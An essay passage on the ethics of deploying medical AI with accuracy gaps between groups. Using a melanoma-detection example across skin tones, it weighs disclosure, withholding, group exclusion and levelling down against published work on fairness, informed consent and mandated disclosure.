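| Withhold it from everyone until the gap is fixed | 2,100 | 60 |
| Equalise by lowering accuracy for light-skinned patients | 2,250 | 75 |

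Disclosing the gap and deploying the software to everyone lets doctors find at least as many cancers in each group as any other position would. Giving extra weight to dark-skinned patients doesn't change this, so anyone who prefers another position needs a reason beyond the cancers found this year. The table assumes that disclosure doesn't change how doctors use the software. But they might refer more dark-skinned patients to specialists, or distrust the software and go back to finding 60% of cancers.

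In *The selective deployment of AI in healthcare*, Vandersluis and Savulescu (2024) defend withholding software from groups it serves badly, but only when including those groups would do them more harm than good. If a melanoma tool still benefits dark-skinned patients overall, they would offer it to everyone, with accurate figures for each group.

Often nobody knows whether a tool helps or harms a group. Vandersluis and Savulescu discuss DermAssist, a Google app for skin conditions released in Europe in 2021. Google trained the model on 16,530 samples, of which only 46 came from people with the darkest skin type, and validated it on 4,146, of which only one did, although the model covered 26 conditions. Google said it had gathered more data before the launch, but there are no public figures on how the app performs in use. With so little evidence, excluding a group can be a reasonable precaution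 until someone has tested the tool on that group.

The argument for withholding software from everyone is that a company may put off fixing a product that already sells. In the example, a year's delay would leave 615 melanomas unrecognised. If the company closed the gap by raising the figure for dark-skinned patients to 90%, the software would find 15 more melanomas a year. A year's delay would therefore make up for the missed cancers only if it brought the repair forward by 41 years.

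That calculation counts every patient equally. Vandersluis and Savulescu prefer the philosopher Derek Parfit's *priority view*, which gives more weight, but not infinitely more, to benefits for worse-off people. If finding a melanoma in a dark-skinned patient counted five times as much, the 41 years would fall to nine. The answer also depends heavily on how rare the disease is in the smaller group. If each group had 1,000 patients and everyone counted equally, a year's delay would be worthwhile if it brought the repair forward by about two years and four months. Vandersluis and Savulescu warn against extending their conclusions to common conditions such as diabetes without further research.

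If accuracy were lowered for light-skinned patients, the model would miss 450 more of their melanomas and find no more in dark-skinned patients. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that standard methods for making models fair often level down in this way. The methods look for the most accurate model that also treats groups equally on some measure. Changing the outputs the model is least sure of reduces accuracy the least, so the methods change those outputs in both groups, improving the results for one and worsening them for the other. A developer who then reports only the size of the remaining gap hides that one group is worse off.

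Levelling down is an improvement in itself only to someone who values equality regardless of its effect on people. Mittelstadt and colleagues cite Jackson, Mississippi, which closed all its public swimming pools in response to a desegregation order. They see a better case for levelling down as a temporary protest. A county in Oregon once suspended all marriage licences to hasten the recognition of same-sex marriage, and developers could similarly hold back a model's accuracy to force a repair. In the melanoma example, such a protest would leave 450 more melanomas a year unrecognised, compared with 615 if the health service withheld the software.

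Mittelstadt and colleagues would instead set a minimum standard for every group. The health service could do this without altering the model, by lowering the threshold for dark-skinned patients until the software finds, say, 85% of their melanomas. More of them would get false alarms, but light-skinned patients would lose nothing unless specialists ran out of appointments. In a test on US income data, this approach raised the rate of favourable predictions for women to the men's rate without lowering the men's. It usually lowers overall accuracy more than levelling down does. Even so, a deployer that discloses a gap without considering a different threshold has not done all it can with a fixed model.

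### The argument from informed consent

Kiener (2020), in *Artificial intelligence in medicine and the disclosure of risks*, bases a duty to disclose on the patient's right to decide. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Patients have a right to decide what doctors do to their bodies, and they exercise it by giving or refusing consent.
2. Consent is valid only if the patient knows the relevant facts. These include any risk that is serious or likely enough to matter to a reasonable person or to this particular patient.
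3. The chance that biased software will give a wrong result can be such a risk.
4. Therefore, a doctor who uses the software must sometimes tell the patient about its bias.

One objection to the first premise is that a right over one's body does not obviously include a right over how a doctor thinks. *Patient Refusal of LLM-Assisted Care*, a 2026 article, considers patients' claims about a doctor's reasoning tools less well established than their claims about treatment. However, it counts among the more defensible grounds for refusing uncertainty about whether anyone has validated a model in the patient's population. Kiener answers the objection by arguing that doctors' duty to warn extends beyond cases that require consent. They don't need formal consent to prescribe a medicine, for example, but may still have to mention its dangers. Checking a photograph of a mole would probably require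 only a warning, while surgery based on the result would require consent.

The second premise leaves open who decides which risks are relevant. Kiener follows a 2015 British case, *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board*, which scholars take to mean that doctors should disclose a risk of paralysis even if it is well below 1%. In the US, according to *Leveraging law and ethics to promote safe and reliable AI/ML in healthcare*, some states judge disclosure by what a reasonable patient would want to know, and others by what a reasonable doctor would disclose. Under the second test, if doctors generally don't tell patients about biased software, that helps to justify not telling them.

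The third premise is the easiest to challenge. A patient deciding about treatment has to compare their own options, whereas an accuracy gap compares them with other patients. A dark-skinned patient with melanoma has a 75% chance that the doctor will recognise it with the software and a 60% chance without it. The 90% figure for light-skinned patients doesn't affect that choice, so a doctor could argue that only the 75% and the 60% need disclosing. Kiener would reply that worse care because of race or sex can wrong patients as well as harm them, which gives the risk special significance. This reply is more persuasive if someone could have prevented the gap, for instance by collecting more data.

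Another objection to this premise is that doctors are biased too, and nobody expects them to warn patients about it. Kiener replies that patients know people are prejudiced but tend to overrate machines, so a doctor who says nothing about biased software is likely to mislead them. Kiener also argues that patients should know about a risk before they take responsibility for it. If a doctor's own prejudice causes a mistake, the patient can blame the doctor, but if biased software causes it and the doctor did nothing wrong, a patient who gave valid consent has accepted the risk and can't complain later.

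The first reply will become weaker as people learn that AI can be biased. The second assumes that patients who consent should take on responsibility for the software's mistakes, which is open to dispute.

Some philosophers deny that clinicians have a duty to tell patients when they use machine learning. *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning* (Hatherley, 2024) finds none of the four main arguments for this duty convincing, including those based on risk and autonomy. Hatherley's own thesis, *Data over dialogue* (2025), defends the opposite view, partly because patients can't refuse software they don't know about. *AI-Enhanced Healthcare* points out that patients may not think to ask about it either.

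This debate is mostly about whether doctors must mention AI at all. A patient can know that a doctor uses software without knowing that it misses a quarter of melanomas in people like them. Even if Kiener is right, the argument shows only that disclosure is necessary, not that it is enough. A patient may reasonably consent to the best tool on offer even when the health service should have bought a better one.

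### Objections to relying on disclosure

Disclosure can shift a problem to people who can't solve it. A patient who learns that the software often misses melanoma on dark skin can see a dermatologist instead only if there is one nearby and they can afford it. The experiments with warnings showed that people may distrust an output without knowing what to do instead. The deployer can address this objection by providing a second check along with the warning. Vandersluis and Savulescu want groups excluded from software to have easier, subsidised access to human diagnosis, and doctors to be better trained in assessing them. Patients offered the software despite a known gap have a similar claim to this help.

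In other cases the affected person never hears of the gap. Fertility clinics use software to help choose embryos, and *Ethics of artificial intelligence in embryo assessment* reports that it is unclear how many clinics tell patients or let them opt out. People whose photographs the police search have even less say. A regulator or hospital can act for the people affected if it has the figures and the power to use them. But those people still have not consented, so the deployer has to justify the system by its effects on them.

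Disclosure may also protect the deployer more than the patient. Hatherley warns that a duty to disclose could help those responsible avoid accountability for harm from improper uses of medical AI. Kiener's argument about responsibility shows how this could happen, although Kiener limits the transfer of responsibility to cases where doctors met professional standards. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics*, a 2026 review, describes consent as "a process rather than a liability waiver." Lawmakers could write that principle into law by stating that a warning does not reduce the deployer's liability. A published gap could even help an injured patient in court, because the hospital could no longer claim ignorance of it.

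A broader objection is that compulsory disclosure rarely works. *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (Ben-Shahar and Schneider, 2010) reviews evidence from lending, medicine and consumer contracts. In one study of conversations between doctors and patients, only 9% of decisions met the researchers' criteria for being fully informed. Even immediately after a thorough explanation, patients could commonly answer only a third to a half of simple questions about it. When a company hid a $1,000 offer in a software licence, nobody claimed the money until four months and 3,000 downloads later.

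In *More Than You Wanted to Know*, Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2014) argue that such failures are inevitable, because disclosure works only if lawmakers, companies and readers all do their part well. They also argue that disclosure crowds out better regulation, and they conclude that it "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good."

Bubb (2015), in *TMI?*, accepts much of this criticism but not the conclusion. The evidence mainly concerns disclosures meant to help people deliberate, such as the many documents that come with a mortgage. Other disclosures push people towards a particular choice, and Bubb recommends testing which ones work. A short instruction to send a dark-skinned patient to a specialist is closer to this second kind, and it could protect the patient even if the doctor never studied the figures. But a message that works by steering patients does not give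 them the understanding that informed consent requires, so Bubb's reply supports disclosure more as a safety measure than as a basis for consent.

Ben-Shahar and Schneider's evidence is also mostly about lay people making unfamiliar decisions, so it is weaker evidence against giving accuracy figures to regulators or to hospital staff who regularly evaluate software. Their worry that disclosure will replace better regulation still applies, since a government could require a table of error rates instead of setting a minimum accuracy.

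### Stigma and lost data

Naming a group can stigmatise it. A doctor who reads that a system is less accurate on dark skin may decide that dark-skinned patients are difficult cases, when the cause is that the developer had few images of them. A warning can reduce this risk by stating the cause, if the developer knows it, and by referring to skin tone in the photograph instead of ethnicity.

A warning could also drive people away from a service and leave its developer with less data about them. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, describe a similar feedback loop in which errors drive people away. People who experience more errors are more likely to leave. The developer then retrains the model on data from those who stayed, so the new model may serve the shrinking group even worse. In a simple version:

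users next round = current users × (1 − error rate) + new users

Suppose 1,000 new people from each of two groups join in every round, and users leave at their group's error rate, which is 10% for group A and 30% for group B. Each group stops growing when departures equal arrivals, at 10,000 users for A and about 3,300 for B. Group B then makes up half of the newcomers but only a quarter of the users whose data will train the next model.

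Hashimoto and colleagues simulated this loop with two groups of equal size. The model was about equally accurate for both at first, but small random differences grew with each retraining, and after 500 rounds there were almost no data from one of the groups. They also had 1,000 online workers copy tweets in either African-American English or standard American English, using software that suggested the next word, and then say whether they would keep using it. The researchers used the answers to simulate how the two groups of users would change over time. In the African-American English group, a training method that gives more weight to badly served users raised the share who would stay from 70% to 85%. However, the researchers assigned the dialects to the workers, so the answers may not reflect how speakers of that dialect would react.

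In these simulations, people leave because of errors, and nobody warns them about a gap. A warning could make them leave faster. If it raised the share of group B leaving each round from 30% to 50%, the group would settle at 2,000 users, or a sixth of the total. Losing these users would not make a fixed model less accurate, but it could make the model's replacement worse.

The argument fits medicine less well. *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) suggests that users of a diagnostic system stay if it classifies them correctly, but a patient with a missed melanoma may not discover the mistake for months. Excluding a group from the software would also lose more data than a warning would, since the group would supply no data from use. In either case, the developer can collect images and confirmed diagnoses separately. Hiding the gap to keep people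 using the software would put them at risk without their consent to benefit future patients.

### When the facts change

The case for disclosing the gap and deploying to everyone depends on the software helping both groups. The table shows which positions still hold after three changes to the example.

| Change | Disclose and deploy to everyone | Deploy only where it works well | Withhold from everyone | Lower accuracy for the better-served group |
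|---|---|---|---|---|
| For dark-skinned patients, the software is worse than doctors alone | No | Yes | Only if nobody can reliably tell whom to exclude | No |
| A better model is available | Only until the switch | No, if the old model still helps everyone | No | No |
| Patients have no doctor to turn to | Yes, if the software is better than nothing | Only if it harms the excluded group | No | No |

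Suppose the software lowers the share of melanomas found in dark-skinned patients from 60% to 50%. Using it for everyone would still find 590 more cancers in total, but 10 fewer in dark-skinned patients. Vandersluis and Savulescu reject treating those 10 patients as "collateral damage". Using the software only for light-skinned patients avoids this harm and keeps their whole benefit. A warning would be as effective only if doctors ignored the software for every dark-skinned patient, and the experiments give little reason to expect that.

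Vandersluis and Savulescu find exclusion easiest to defend for a University of Cambridge model that predicts how women with breast cancer will respond to treatment. It uses data from almost a million women and leaves out men, who have about one case for every 100 in women. The disease also differs biologically between the sexes, so using the model on men could harm them. Leaving them out makes them no worse off than before.

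Excluding dark-skinned patients is harder to justify because of past injustice in medicine. Vandersluis and Savulescu argue that it still differs from turning them away from an emergency room, because a hospital can admit everyone simply by deciding to, but it can't create an accurate model without the necessary data. They admit that the data may be missing because nobody tried hard enough to collect them, and that a company as rich as Google could probably afford to. They therefore want exclusion to be temporary and public, and they want regulators to check that it has a good scientific reason and that the developer carries out its plan to include the group.

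Excluding a group also requires a reliable way to tell who belongs to it. If there isn't one, Vandersluis and Savulescu favour delaying the software for everyone. *Generalization*, a 2024 article on clinical AI, adds that excluding people by social category instead of biology could spread existing injustice. This is a reason to exclude patients by the skin tone in the photograph, which affects the software directly, rather than by their recorded ethnicity.

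Now suppose that the original software still helps everyone, but another model finds 90% of melanomas in both groups at a similar cost. If the health service keeps the old model, it will miss 15 more melanomas a year in dark-skinned patients, and publishing the gap does not excuse that. The consent argument supports the same conclusion, because doctors also have to tell patients about available alternatives.

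The choice is less clear if the new model finds 88% of melanomas in both groups. Switching would find 13 more melanomas in dark-skinned patients and 60 fewer in light-skinned ones. This is not levelling down, because one group gains. On the priority view, the switch would be right if each melanoma found in a dark-skinned patient counted at least 4.6 times as much as one found in a light-skinned patient. But the health service could avoid the trade-off by using the old model for light-skinned patients and the new one for dark-skinned patients, if it can pay for both.

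In the last variation, patients live far from any doctor and have only an app. Suppose that people would recognise 30% of melanomas on dark skin in time without the app, and 50% with it. The app is less accurate than a doctor but better than having no app, so excluding patients with dark skin would do harm. Their consent means less when they have no other option. Disclosure still helps, because a patient who knows that the app misses half of these melanomas is less likely to take a negative result as an all-clear, and may travel to a doctor if the mole changes.

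Job applicants and criminal suspects can't refuse the software, so telling them about an accuracy gap may help them challenge a mistake but won't let them avoid one. If the software treats their group worse than human decision-makers would, the deployer should fix it or stop using it on them.
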